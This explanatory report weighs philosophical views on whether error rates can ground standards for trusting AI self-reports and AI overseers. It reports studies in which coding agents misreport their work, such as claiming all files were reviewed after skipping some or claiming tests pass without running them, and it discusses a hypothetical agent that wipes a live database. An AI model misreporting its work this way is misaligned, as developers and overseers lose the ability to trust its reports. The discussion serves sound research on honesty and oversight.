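# How far measured reliability can ground standards for AI self-reports and oversight

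## What is reported, what is measured and what a standard does

An AI self-report is a statement by an AI system about what work it did, how sure it is of an answer, why it gave that answer or what state it is in. People rely on these statements because checking everything the system did takes so long. For example, suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a program built around a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands with little supervision, to review the hundred files of a payments service before release. The agent returns a list of findings and the line "All files reviewed." The developer can check that line against the record of the agent's commands, or accept it as true and release the service.

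Researchers can measure how often such lines are true. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, set twelve models to reviews of this sort; in 67.9% of runs the agent skipped at least one file, and most of the reports on those runs gave no hint of the gap. A figure like that bears on the developer's choice without settling it. The cost of a missed defect matters too, and some philosophers would add things that no error rate captures, such as whether the line has any connection with the reading, or who answers for it if it is false. At issue is how far measured error rates can support rules for trusting self-reports, and also rules for accepting oversight as adequate. (An overseer is a person or machine that checks an AI system's outputs or actions and can stop or correct them.)

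### How one can check a self-report

Checking a report requires ground truth, an independently established fact to compare it with. Ground truth is available for some self-reports but not for others.

Claims about work done are the easiest to check, because the software around the agent, not the agent itself, logs each command and file access. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares this log with the plan and closing summary that the agent writes. "I edited the config file" can be checked directly against the log entries. "All tests pass" is harder to check because it describes an outcome, so the log has to contain the action that would have established it. In one session examined in the paper, the agent made that claim after reading files and running text searches over the tests, but without running any of them.

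Even a full log can fail to settle whether a claim is true. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them. They distinguish claims that the record contradicts from claims that go further than the record supports, which may still be true. Of 395 withdrawn or corrected claims, they left 56 unclassified because the records did not establish what state the work had been in.

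A test of stated confidence measures calibration, the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. The test requires many questions whose answers someone can mark right or wrong, because a system that reports 90% confidence and then gets a question wrong may still have given a good report.

Explanations of reasoning leave no trace of this kind. When a system writes that it turned down a loan application because of the applicant's income, no log entry records what caused that output. Researchers therefore change the supposed cause and see whether the answer changes. A related method works for some internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) injects a concept into a model's internal activity and tests whether the model reports it. Because the experimenters chose the concept, they know what a correct report would be. *A mechanistic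 study of language model introspection* (2026) uses the same method but holds the visible text fixed while the hidden state changes, so that the model cannot get the answer from the text.

For reports of experience or emotion, no one agrees on what would count as ground truth. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the same model can play a character that claims to be conscious and a character that denies it. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced both kinds of statement through the training of two small, openly documented model families and concluded that a denial instilled by training is no better as evidence than an affirmation instilled the same way.

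### Reliability, consistency and validity

Reliability, consistency and validity are easy to confuse. Reliability is how often a process gives correct results under stated conditions. Consistency is how closely repeated measurements agree, whether or not they are correct. Validity is whether a test measures what people say it measures.

Psychologists use "reliability" for what this report calls consistency. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) follows that usage, defining reliability as the stability of a measurement across repetitions, paraphrases and time. An agent that ends every job with "All files reviewed" is perfectly consistent, but its reliability, as this report uses the word, depends on whether it reviewed the files.

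*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes two ways to check a model's consistency. Test-retest checks repeat the same prompt, while parallel-forms checks reword the prompt but keep its meaning. Repetition is still necessary when a model is set to its least random mode, because hardware rounding and unannounced model updates can still change the output.

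Low consistency does limit what a report can be good for. Psychologists have a rule for this, which *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) applies to language models: if a questionnaire's test-retest correlation is 0.40, its scores can correlate with even a perfectly measured behaviour at no more than √0.40, or about 0.63. High consistency gives no guarantee in the other direction. The questionnaire in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) yielded stable scores on five traits. On four of the five, the scores predicted neither how people perceived a model's behaviour nor objective measures of that behaviour. What those four traits lacked is predictive validity, in the list of components that *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) takes over from measurement theory. (The questionnaire's designers allow that survey prompts may bring out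 a "survey-taking" persona, in which case the gap would be partly one of format.)

Accuracy does not guarantee validity either. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give the example of a hiring model that accurately predicts how long employees stay. Its accuracy does not justify an employer in reading a low score as a sign of poor diligence, because people also leave over working conditions or for better offers. A similar problem arises in file reviews. Smyth's team count a file as touched once a line found in no other file has entered the agent's context. This is a sensible, lenient test of whether the agent opened every file, but an agent could pass it every time and still have read very little.

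### How far a report should move belief

Suppose an agent takes on 1,000 tasks, and someone later determines whether it succeeded at each one. It succeeds at 800 and fails at 200. It reports "done" on 760 of the successes and 100 of the failures.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How common success is before any report | 800 / 1,000 | 80% |
| True-positive rate | Share of successes on which the agent reports "done" | 760 / 800 | 95% |
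| False-positive rate | Share of failures on which the agent reports "done" | 100 / 200 | 50% |
| Precision | Share of "done" reports that are correct | 760 / 860 | 88.4% |
| Likelihood ratio | True-positive rate divided by false-positive rate | 95% / 50% | 1.9 |

The likelihood ratio is the factor by which a report should change one's odds. Before the report, the odds of success are 4 to 1. After a "done" report, they are 4 × 1.9, or 7.6 to 1, so the probability of success rises from 80% to 7.6 / 8.6, or 88.4%. Although the agent reports 95% of its successes, its false-positive rate limits the increase.

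Precision alone would not show this. An agent that printed "done" after every task would score 80% precision on the same work, but its likelihood ratio would be 1, so its reports would provide no evidence of whether a task had succeeded. Precision also depends on how hard the tasks are. If the original agent succeeds at only 400 of 1,000 harder tasks but keeps the same true-positive and false-positive rates, it reports "done" on 380 successes and 300 failures, and its precision drops to 55.9%.

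The absence of "done" is more informative than its presence. The agent omits the word on 40 successes and 100 failures, so its absence should lower the estimated probability of success from 80% to 28.6%.

Whether the developer should check then depends on how long a check takes and how much time a missed failure wastes. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and always finds the fault, and a missed failure wastes three hours. After a "done", the chance of failure is 11.6%, so skipping the check loses about 21 minutes on average, and the developer should check. If a missed failure wasted only one hour, the expected loss would be about seven minutes, which is less than the check takes, so the developer should skip it. A developer who wanted 99% precision before skipping the check would need an agent that reports "done" on no more than 7 of its 200 failures.

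Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin use signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, to separate two possible sources of a high false-positive rate. The agent may be poor at telling finished work from unfinished work (low sensitivity), or it may claim too readily that work is finished when the evidence is weak (a loose criterion). Tightening the criterion reduces false claims but leaves more successes unreported, so reducing both errors requires better sensitivity.

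The same arithmetic applies to overseers, where a positive is a fault that the overseer flags. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge whether logs supported agents' claims, then coded 99 of its verdicts by hand. They found 63 claims unsupported. The model had flagged 26 of those, a true-positive rate of 41%, and 7 of the 36 supported claims, a false-positive rate of 19%. The likelihood ratio is about 2.1, hardly better than the imaginary agent's. They had sampled evenly across types of verdict, so these rates may not hold across all the model's verdicts, but the result was poor enough that they based no conclusions on its verdicts.

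### The parts of a standard

A standard is a rule stating what someone must show before others rely on a report or accept oversight as adequate. A usable standard specifies a claim, a process, a test, a threshold, and who must show that the process meets the threshold.

For the file review, the claim "All files reviewed" has to be restated as something that can be confirmed from a log, perhaps that every line of every listed file entered the agent's context. The process being measured includes more than the model. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin want a report of any measurement to state the model version, standing instructions, tools and sampling settings, because an error rate applies to that combination and may not hold if the combination changes.

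A rate also means little unless the reader knows how it was measured. *One note in three* (2026) is a census of errors made by AI scribes, programs that draft clinical notes from consultations. The share of notes with a flagged error rose from 28% to 97% when only the reviewers' standard changed. If two vendors publish different error rates, a hospital comparing them might therefore be seeing a difference in how the notes were reviewed rather than in how accurate they are.

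Mukundan and colleagues deny that any single accuracy threshold could establish validity. They argue that the evidence required should depend on the claim, how severe the errors are, who bears them, whether they can be reversed, and what the alternatives are. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on lawyers' use of AI, likewise proposes reporting failure rates for each task and letting users set their own threshold for each. This fits the arithmetic above, where the same 88.4% justified skipping the check at one price but not at another.

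*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) assigns the job of showing all this to developers and decision-making authorities, since the people whom a decision affects can rarely do the statistics. Mukundan and colleagues divide the job further between the provider, which supplies evidence of what the system can do and where it is known to fail, and the organisation that deploys the system, which justifies its use in the local setting. They also want the rule to name who can suspend use and which changes, such as a new model, require fresh evidence.

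### Three views, and where they part

Durán (2025) defends a "computational reliabilism" according to which an algorithm's reliability can justify belief in its output without an account of its inner workings. Šekrst holds that a machine's statement is evidence of its inner states only if the statement is about that machine and causally connected with the states it reports. Smart, James and colleagues (2020) argue in *Why reliabilism is not enough* that someone must be answerable however accurate the system is, and that where a deployment needs moral justification, reliability has to come with robust human processes around the machine's outputs.

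An extreme case illustrates the disagreement over causes. Suppose an agent's training rewarded the line "All files reviewed", and the agent has so far read every file on every job. Its record is perfect, yet it would have produced the same line after skipping half the files. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) states the general worry that a belief can be justified and true, but true for a reason disconnected from the justification. Defenders of the record can reasonably reply that a record without failures yields no false-positive rate, so it is incomplete by their own criteria, and that a few deliberately interrupted reviews would expose the agent. That works for file reviews, where a tester can arrange failures at will, but it is much less clear how one would arrange a false report of distress.

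The views divide over these questions:

- Does a run of true reports earn trust if the reports would have read the same had the facts been otherwise?
- Which cases belong in the rate? The set over which someone computes a reliability figure, its reference class, might be all coding tasks or only long reviews of payment code, and the figure may differ a lot between them.
- Do rates from tests hold once the system is in everyday use?
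- What should a rule require where there is no ground truth? A standard built on error rates has nothing to count there, while one built on causes can at least ask where the sentence came from.
- Can overseers, human or machine, be held to the same measures as the systems they watch?
- Could an error rate ever be low enough to replace a person who has to explain a mistake and put it right?

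## The view that a good record of accuracy is enough

In "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979), the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if the process behind it tends "to produce beliefs that are true rather than false". On this theory, someone who sees a cup in good light can be justified in believing it is there, without knowing that eyesight is reliable or being able to explain how it works. A guess would not be justified, because guessing is not a reliable process. Philosophers call the theory externalist because it allows a belief to be justified by something the believer could not offer as a reason.

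On this theory, the developer in the payments service review can reasonably believe "All files reviewed" if such reports are usually true. The developer doesn't need to know what went on inside the agent, or whether it understands the word "reviewed". Much of the view's appeal is that it applies the same test to a thermometer, a witness and a language model, and nobody first has to settle what machines know or mean.

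### Why reliabilists look outside the machine

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, applied this way of thinking to computing. Nobody can go through a large simulation line by line and judge which steps matter, as a mathematician can with a proof. In 2009 Humphreys called such a process epistemically opaque, meaning that the person relying on it does not know everything about it that bears on whether to believe the result. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, reports that Humphreys blamed speed. A person could in principle examine every step of a computation that ran slowly enough, but scientists need computers because they run fast. Humphreys concluded that scientists would have to give up the demand for transparency, and he turned instead to the proportion of accurate outputs.

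Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, argue that using a second program to explain the first raises the same problem for the second. Suppose a bank uses an explaining program to show why its credit model turned someone down. The explanation helps only if it describes the credit model correctly, and the explaining program may be biased or miss an important mechanism. A third program could check the second, but it would need checking too. Eventually the bank must either find an explainer simple enough for people to inspect or accept one as reliable without inspecting it, in which case it is already relying on a reliabilist justification.

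### What computational reliabilism requires

In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed computational reliabilism, on which a belief based on a computer's result is justified if a reliable computational process produced the result. They listed four sources of evidence that a process is reliable:

- verification and validation, which check that the program meets its specification and that its results fit the data
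- robustness analysis, which checks whether results survive changes in the assumptions
- the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge

Durán and Formanek's view is already stricter than Goldman's theory. As Schmidt and Blatt (2026) point out in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Goldman requires only that the process be reliable, whereas Durán and Formanek also expect its users to give reasons for believing it is reliable.

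Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator". *Technical performance* includes accuracy, error rates, how developers collected the data and how well the program performs when the domain changes. *Computer-based scientific practice* concerns whether the program uses sound concepts, theories and expert knowledge. *Social construction of reliability* refers to the debate, testing and replication through which a community accepts or rejects the outputs.

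Durán also treats reliability as a propensity, not just a count of past successes. A reliable algorithm would usually give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not yet come up. So his account does not class the agent whose training rewarded the line "All files reviewed" as reliable if the range includes interrupted reviews, even though all its past reports were true.

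Durán's main example of why accuracy is not enough is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They used about 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of them of people without convictions. Durán gives the network's accuracy as about 95%, but the underlying figure, 0.954, is an area under a curve. It measures how often the network ranks a random "criminal" face above a random "non-criminal" one, which is not quite the share of faces it classifies correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence against overfitting, where a model fits quirks of its training data.

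Durán still denies that the network justifies believing that a given person is a criminal. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network models neither. Someone who thinks a good record of accuracy is enough could answer that Wu and Zhang tested the network on the wrong cases. Durán himself wonders whether the network would be as accurate on a larger and more diverse set of faces.

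That answer works less well for another of his cases. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied models that predict the risk of pneumonia patients, and found that the models rated asthmatic patients as low risk, which was statistically accurate. But doctors assumed that the scores applied to patients receiving the same care, when care actually varied with the patient's background. A doctor who gave an asthmatic patient less care because of a "low risk" score could do harm even though the prediction was correct. More test cases of the same sort would not have revealed this problem, because the predictions were right and the doctors had misunderstood what was being predicted.

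The social indicators were effective in the case of BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system that identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers objected that the drug could weaken antiviral defences and so endanger immunodeficient patients. The team that had used the system largely accepted this limit on the system's advice.

These additions make the theory more plausible but harder to turn into a rule. Durán does not rank or weigh the indicators, and he says their importance varies with the context. Two assessors could therefore agree on all the evidence about an algorithm and still disagree about whether it is reliable, and the theory provides no way to settle the disagreement.

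### Lenses, litmus and neural networks

Scientific practice seems to support the reliabilists. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, notes that seventeenth-century astronomers could not explain how their lenses magnified, yet Galileo kept refining his telescopes. Alchemists tested acidity with litmus centuries before anyone had the concept of pH. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before John Vane showed in 1971 how it acts on inflammation. If a record of success was good enough for lenses and aspirin, it seems it should be good enough for a program too.

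Duede accepts the history of instruments but doubts that it applies to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. A thermometer works because mercury expands at a consistent rate when heated. Once users have found the limits within which the thermometer works, this physical process guarantees that it will keep working within them. No such process connects a network's output to the thing it describes, because the computer only calculates the output as a mathematical function of the input.

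Some instruments, such as simulations, rely on theory instead. Scientists can defend a simulation because they know which principles it applies and when those principles hold. They know the arithmetic a deep network performs, but not what general rules, if any, that arithmetic implements.

Deep learning does not fit the category of expert either. A physicist may reasonably accept a theorem on a mathematician's word, but only because someone can check the proof. Duede argues that even if a network has reasons for its outputs, people cannot evaluate them. He does not think that test scores can substitute for this evaluation, partly because networks with equal scores can behave very differently in use. He still believes that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but he claims that the justification is of a new kind, which philosophers have yet to work out.

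Duede may draw the contrast with instruments too sharply. Galileo had no theory to guarantee that his lenses would keep working, but he had good reason to think that light travelled from the planet through the glass to his eye. A coding agent's report may or may not have a comparable link to the work it describes. The comparison with experts also needs updating, since many language models now print their reasoning. People can evaluate this reasoning, but that helps only if the printed reasoning produced the answer.

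### Which record counts

Suppose a coding agent reports "Bug fixed" after working on a Python program, and the developer looks up how often such reports are true. The figures below are invented.

| Class of "Bug fixed" reports | Reports checked | True reports | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model | 10,000 | 8,500 | 85% |
| This model on Python debugging | 800 | 752 | 94% |
| This model with this prompt | 20 | 12 | 60% |

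The new report belongs to all three classes. If justification requires a rate of at least 90%, the developer is justified according to the middle row but not the other two. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman set out this difficulty in 1998 as the generality problem. Each belief comes from a single event, which is an instance of many types of process with different rates. Until reliabilists say which type counts, their theory does not determine whether the belief is justified.

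Choosing the narrowest class does not help. That class contains only this report, so its rate is 100% if the report is true and 0% if it is false. To calculate the rate, the developer would already have to know whether the report is true. Small classes also give poor estimates. For example, 12 true reports out of 20 are compatible with an underlying rate of about 39% to 78%.

Judging a model by the record of a very wide class is no better. Duede considers using the record of deep learning as a whole and rejects the idea, partly because nobody has access to the many failed attempts to train a reliable model. Even with access, a scientist would learn little from those failures about a particular model that works.

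One reply is that reliability was always local, so an algorithm may be reliable in one context and not in another. Durán accepts this and cites Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for cancer diagnosis and treatment. It had success in the United States, although journalists later reported that IBM had exaggerated its merits. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched, or nearly matched, the best diagnosis of local doctors. This measures agreement, so it does not by itself show who was right. But accepting that reliability is local leaves open where its boundaries lie. Durán quotes Stefan Buijsman, who says that an answer requires a method for determining the range of cases over which to measure reliability.

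The philosopher Hans Reichenbach suggested that probabilities in general be based on the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. In the example, his rule favours the Python debugging class, at least until the developer has checked more reports made with the current prompt. The low figure for the prompt is still a reason to check those reports first. The rule can also fail to pick out a single class, since a report may belong to two narrow classes, such as long jobs and old code, neither of which contains the other.

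The problem is more manageable for someone writing a standard than for a philosopher defining justification. A standard can specify the class of cases before anyone measures the rate, which prevents a vendor from choosing the class with the best result afterwards. The choice will be partly conventional, but so are the classes that insurers use to set premiums. Because the rate depends on the class, a standard cannot treat "the reliability of the model" as a single figure.

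### Rare but egregious errors

Humphreys came to think that a high proportion of accurate outputs was not enough to make a process reliable. In a 2020 talk, he argued that a single error can be so serious that people should stop regarding the process as reliable, even if the error is too rare to shift the overall rate. Durán illustrates this with a face-recognition program that helps the police identify suspects. The program has an excellent record, but then it wrongly identifies an innocent person as a suspect. On Humphreys' view, the program no longer provides a basis for knowledge, even if its average accuracy remains high.

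Durán's answer to the objection depends on whether the error was systematic or a random fluke, which he calls "epistemic bad luck". He suggests running the algorithm again under similar conditions to find out. If the same egregious error recurs, it is almost certainly systematic; otherwise, people may keep their assessment of the algorithm.

If conditions have changed, as when people began wearing surgical masks, Durán recommends suspending the assessment until the old conditions return or developers adapt the program. If people were relying on the wrong evidence, they must give it up once better evidence is available. Durán thinks this applies to the face classifier, whose makers relied on accuracy and ignored theories of crime.

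The relevant evidence may also have been missing altogether. NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. In such cases Durán relies on the community of users, who can cross-check the suspicious output and override the earlier verdict on the system. He admits that this is a partial return to human judgement, and it means that the record of accuracy is not enough on its own.

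The test for bad luck is the weakest part of the answer. Suppose an agent wipes a live database at random once in every 10,000 jobs. After one such accident, a tester who reran the job would almost certainly see nothing wrong and conclude that the accident was bad luck. Yet the agent would wipe about 100 databases over a million jobs. A random error can be a stable feature of a system, and two runs are far too few to show whether it is.

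A rerun is also sometimes impossible. The first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch because software carried over from Ariane 4 tried to store the rocket's horizontal velocity in a format too small for the number. One of the journal's reviewers raised this case with Durán, who replied that it was better understood as reliance on the wrong evidence. That seems right, and it links the disaster to the generality problem, since the software's good record came largely from Ariane 4 flights and Ariane 5 flew differently.

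Reliabilists could give Humphreys a simpler reply by separating how often errors happen from how much harm they do. If each wiped database sets work back by 2,000 hours, one such accident in 10,000 jobs means an average loss of 12 minutes per job. A ten-minute check that always prevents the accident is then worth making every time, even though the agent is safe on 99.99% of jobs. On this reply, the severity of an error affects whether to check the agent's work, but not how reliable the agent is.

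This answers the practical worry but misses part of Humphreys' argument. He says that serious errors can undermine the belief that an agent knows what it is talking about, and some errors do reveal how a process works. Durán mentions a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. One husky photographed in snow and labelled a wolf hardly changes the classifier's average accuracy, but it may lead a researcher to discover that the program relied on the background. Average accuracy would then be a poor guide to how it handles photographs taken in summer. The information in the error justifies the change of mind, and a trivial mistake could have supplied it just as well. Humphreys gives no test for when an error is serious enough to count.

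### Who is relying, and for what

Schmidt and Blatt want to repair computational reliabilism. They object that Durán and Formanek treated reliability as a property of the computer alone, although the theory is about beliefs, which also depend on how a person interprets the computer's output. Their example is a rescue robot that displays the label "door, 100%". A newcomer may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The same display can therefore be part of a reliable process of forming beliefs for one user and an unreliable one for another.

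The invented figures from the earlier table of "done" reports show how much accuracy can differ between two people who rely on the same agent and the same reports. A newcomer who believes all 860 reports is right 88.4% of the time. Suppose that 80 of the 100 false reports and 60 of the 760 true ones came from jobs that changed a database. A developer who knows about this weakness and suspends judgement on those jobs accepts 720 reports, of which 700 are true, and is right 97.2% of the time.

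Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the threshold for calling a process reliable should rise with the moral stakes. They draw on a philosophical puzzle about someone who drives past a crowded bank on Friday, planning to return on Saturday because it is usually open then. If a late deposit would mean only a small fine, most people would say this person knows the bank will be open, but if it would mean disaster, they would want the person to check. Some philosophers infer that the stakes affect whether a belief counts as knowledge, a claim they call pragmatic encroachment. The rescue robot also draws a map of radiation, where a false belief could endanger the public, so the threshold must be very high.

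A reliabilist can accept the point about users without giving up anything important, because the process includes the person. Durán now says it also includes the wider setting in which people design and use an algorithm. The claim about stakes is more contentious. Purists reply that high stakes change what a person should do but not what they know. This dispute makes little difference to a standard, because both sides would demand a lower error rate, or more checking, before anyone relied on a report about radiation.

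Ordinary users can seldom assess reliability for themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt give that job to certifiers, independent institutions that test both the system and the training of its users. Certifiers would need a "construction model" that sets out the main design choices, the problems developers foresee and the steps they have taken against them. Computational reliabilism was supposed to make it unnecessary to look inside the machine, but Schmidt and Blatt conclude that some of this is still necessary.

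### Self-reports and overseers as processes to be measured

A reliabilist judges an agent's self-reports by their accuracy, like any of its other outputs. People usually grant each other some authority about their own plans and feelings, but a reliabilist grants an agent only as much as its accuracy rate supports. If an agent describes in detail how it reviewed a set of files, the description adds nothing unless it leaves readers with more true beliefs. Anyone who publishes an accuracy rate must also state which jobs it covers and what readers knew.

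If a model's reports of experiences such as distress happened to be reliable, Goldman's theory would count beliefs based on them as justified, even though nobody could find out that the reports were reliable. A regulator could not base a standard on such a justification. Durán and Formanek's version is more useful here because it requires reasons for thinking a process reliable, but it is hard to see how anyone could meet that requirement without some case in which the truth is known.

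A reliabilist judges human and program overseers by the same test. If a human reviewer catches 60 of 100 faults and a program catches 80 on the same work, with the same number of false alarms, a reliabilist prefers the program even if it cannot explain its verdicts. Durán and Pozzi would call this a judgement about reliance. Trust, in their terms, also involves an "extra factor" such as goodwill or commitment, and some philosophers deny that a machine can have it.

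The most important measure is how reliable the agent and overseer are together. An overseer that catches 80% of faults in general may catch far fewer of those a particular agent makes, especially if the two come from the same underlying model and tend to miss the same things. An overseer that catches fewer faults overall but has different blind spots could then be the better choice.

Measuring an overseer's accuracy also requires someone to establish which outputs were faulty. If another program does that, its error rate is in question too, which leads to the same regress that Durán and Pozzi found in explanations. Testers can stop the regress by planting the faults themselves, so that they know what the overseer should find.

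## The view that a report must be caused by what it reports

Suppose a company trains a chatbot to answer tax questions and to tell every user "I am 90% accurate." The company chose that sentence because it sounds reassuring, without measuring the chatbot's accuracy. By luck, the chatbot does answer 90% of tax questions correctly. An update then lowers its accuracy to 70%, but it still tells users that it is 90% accurate.

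The sentence was true before the update and false afterwards, but it was never evidence of the chatbot's accuracy. The chatbot was certain to produce it whether its accuracy was 90% or 70%, so the sentence has a likelihood ratio of 1, as does "done" from an agent that prints it after every task.

If the company had instead measured 90% first and then trained the chatbot to repeat the figure, the sentence would be like the weight printed on a bag of flour, which is evidence of how much the factory put in but not of how much is left.

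*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) distinguishes two properties that the chatbot's sentence conflates. A self-report is faithful if it is accurate, and it has grounding if it arises from the process it describes. Some reports are faithful but lack grounding. In an example from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a model may correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" only because its developers trained it to, not because it has inspected its own architecture. On the causal view, a report without grounding is no evidence for what it reports, even when it is true.

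### Thermometers and witnesses

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, held that a signal carries information about a condition only if it depends lawfully on that condition. His thermometer reads 72°F because his room is at 72°F. Your room may also be at 72°F, but his thermometer carries no information about it, since it would read the same if your room were freezing. Tea leaves that happen to match someone's future carry no information about it either. A barometer does carry information about the coming weather, because its reading depends on the atmospheric conditions that produce the weather.

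The requirement that a report be caused by what it reports can't be taken too literally. A barometer can help predict tomorrow's rain even though the rain doesn't cause today's reading, because the state of the atmosphere causes both. Similarly, an agent's warning that it will probably fail at a job can't be caused by a failure that hasn't happened yet. It may still be good evidence if whatever makes the agent likely to fail also prompts the warning.

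Dretske also held that a signal carries the information that something is so only if the probability of its being so, given the signal, is 1. He compares anything less to drawing a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, where you can't know that the ball is red just from knowing what was in the bag. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, replied that requiring a probability of 1 was a mistake. Suppes seems right about self-reports, because hardly any report by an agent would meet that requirement, and a likelihood ratio can express weaker kinds of dependence.

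The other source of the causal view is the philosophy of testimony. Šekrst cites Jennifer Lackey's 2008 book *Learning from Words* for the idea that a speaker gives evidence about the weather only if the weather is part of why she spoke. But a reliabilist could cite Lackey too, because she requires a speaker's statements to be reliable, whether or not the speaker believes them (Faulkner 2009, *Review, Lackey, "Learning from Words"*).

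Lackey gives the example of Bertha, whose brain lesion makes her mistake each kind of animal for another. Surgery then makes her lie about her beliefs in a pattern that exactly reverses those mistakes. She might see a horse, believe it is a cow, and say "horse", intending to lie. Lackey thinks that people can learn about animals from Bertha's testimony. Faulkner answers that they would be using her as a thermometer rather than taking her word. Either way, the horse causes Bertha to say "horse", so her statement has the right sort of cause even though she is trying to lie. A machine's report could have the right sort of cause in the same way, and nobody would first have to settle whether machines have beliefs.

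### Reference and causation

Šekrst turns these ideas into two conditions on a machine's self-report. The reference condition requires the word "I" to pick out the system that produces the report. She takes it from John Perry's work on thoughts about oneself. In Perry's example, a shopper knows that someone with a torn sack of sugar is making a mess but doesn't realise that he is that person. A language model can likewise write "I am afraid" as a character's line in a story, in which case the fear belongs to the character.

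The causation condition requires that the state play a part in producing the report. You learn nothing about today's weather from a recording of someone saying that it is raining, however honest the speaker was. Šekrst's test asks whether the report would have been different if the state had been different and the prompt the same. The condition doesn't require accuracy. A fuel gauge that always reads a little high meets it, because the needle falls as the tank empties, but a chatbot that is right only by luck does not.

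Some philosophers require more than a causal link between a state and a report before they call the report introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) had a model infer from its own writing how much randomness its settings allowed. They count this as a modest kind of introspection because a causal chain leads from the setting to the answer. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, objects that the model could make the same inference from another system's writing, so nothing in the method ensures that the model's judgement is about itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) adds that a simple detector of unusual internal activity could trigger the sentence "my activations were altered" without the model representing its own state as a state.

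These are good objections to calling such reports introspection, but weaker objections to using them as evidence. A developer who only wants to know the setting can use the inference, as long as the writing came from the system in question.

### Where "I am not conscious" comes from

Šekrst then traced where models get their statements about consciousness. She chose two model families, Pythia and OLMo 2, because their developers have released checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. They then post-train it on much smaller, curated sets of dialogues to turn it into an assistant.

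She examined 66 pretraining checkpoints, 34 from Pythia and 32 from OLMo 2, and three stages of OLMo 2's post-training. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate example dialogues. The second, preference optimisation, trains it towards the preferred answer in each pair. The third, a further round of reinforcement learning, produced the released assistant. She collected about 90,000 continuations using a fixed set of forty test items. Most came from ten questions, such as "Are you conscious?", each asked in five ways, including plainly, inside a story about a chatbot, and after the statement "You are a system with no inner life whatsoever."

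She also counted phrases in the training text. The counts below are for "as an AI language model", the usual opening of a chatbot's denial. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Collection | Used for | Occurrences per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 0 |
| Dolma | Pretraining OLMo 2 (a close stand-in for the actual text) | 0.28 |
| Instruction mixture | Supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 2 | 2,664 |
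| Preference mixture | Preference optimisation of OLMo 2 | 4,907 |

The last figure includes the answers that annotators rejected, so it doesn't show that they preferred the phrase.

OLMo 2 did not pick up the denial during pretraining, although Šekrst had expected it to because its training text dates from a time when chatbots were common. She gave the model the words "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compared the probabilities of six possible next words. After four trillion tokens of pretraining, "feelings" had a probability of 0.0013 and "access" had 0.96, roughly as one would expect from what people usually write that they don't have. After fine-tuning on roughly 0.65 billion tokens, the probability of "feelings" was 0.25. Preference optimisation then cut the share of affirmative answers to the plainly worded questions from 25.2% to 12.4%.

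The resulting denials depended heavily on how she asked. The released assistant denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to "Are you conscious?" When she told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said it was conscious in 19 of 25. When she asked for one word without hedging, it gave 15 denials and 9 affirmations. When she asked it to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human's day in 24 of 25.

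Removing the chat template, the hidden formatting that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, had a larger effect than rewording the question. Without the template, the share of continuations in which the released assistant called itself an AI fell from 33.8% to 5.2%, and affirmative answers to the plain questions rose from 8.0% to 32.4%. Šekrst warns that plain text is unfamiliar to a model trained on chats, so the comparison mixes the effects of removing the template and using a strange format.

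The percentages are also rough. A program labelled the continuations by looking for words such as "no" and "I feel", and the ten questions include "Are you made of parameters?", to which "yes" is correct. The percentages are better for comparing conditions than for estimating how often a model denies being conscious. The phrase counts don't have these problems and are the stronger evidence for where the denial came from.

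### Why denials fare no better than affirmations

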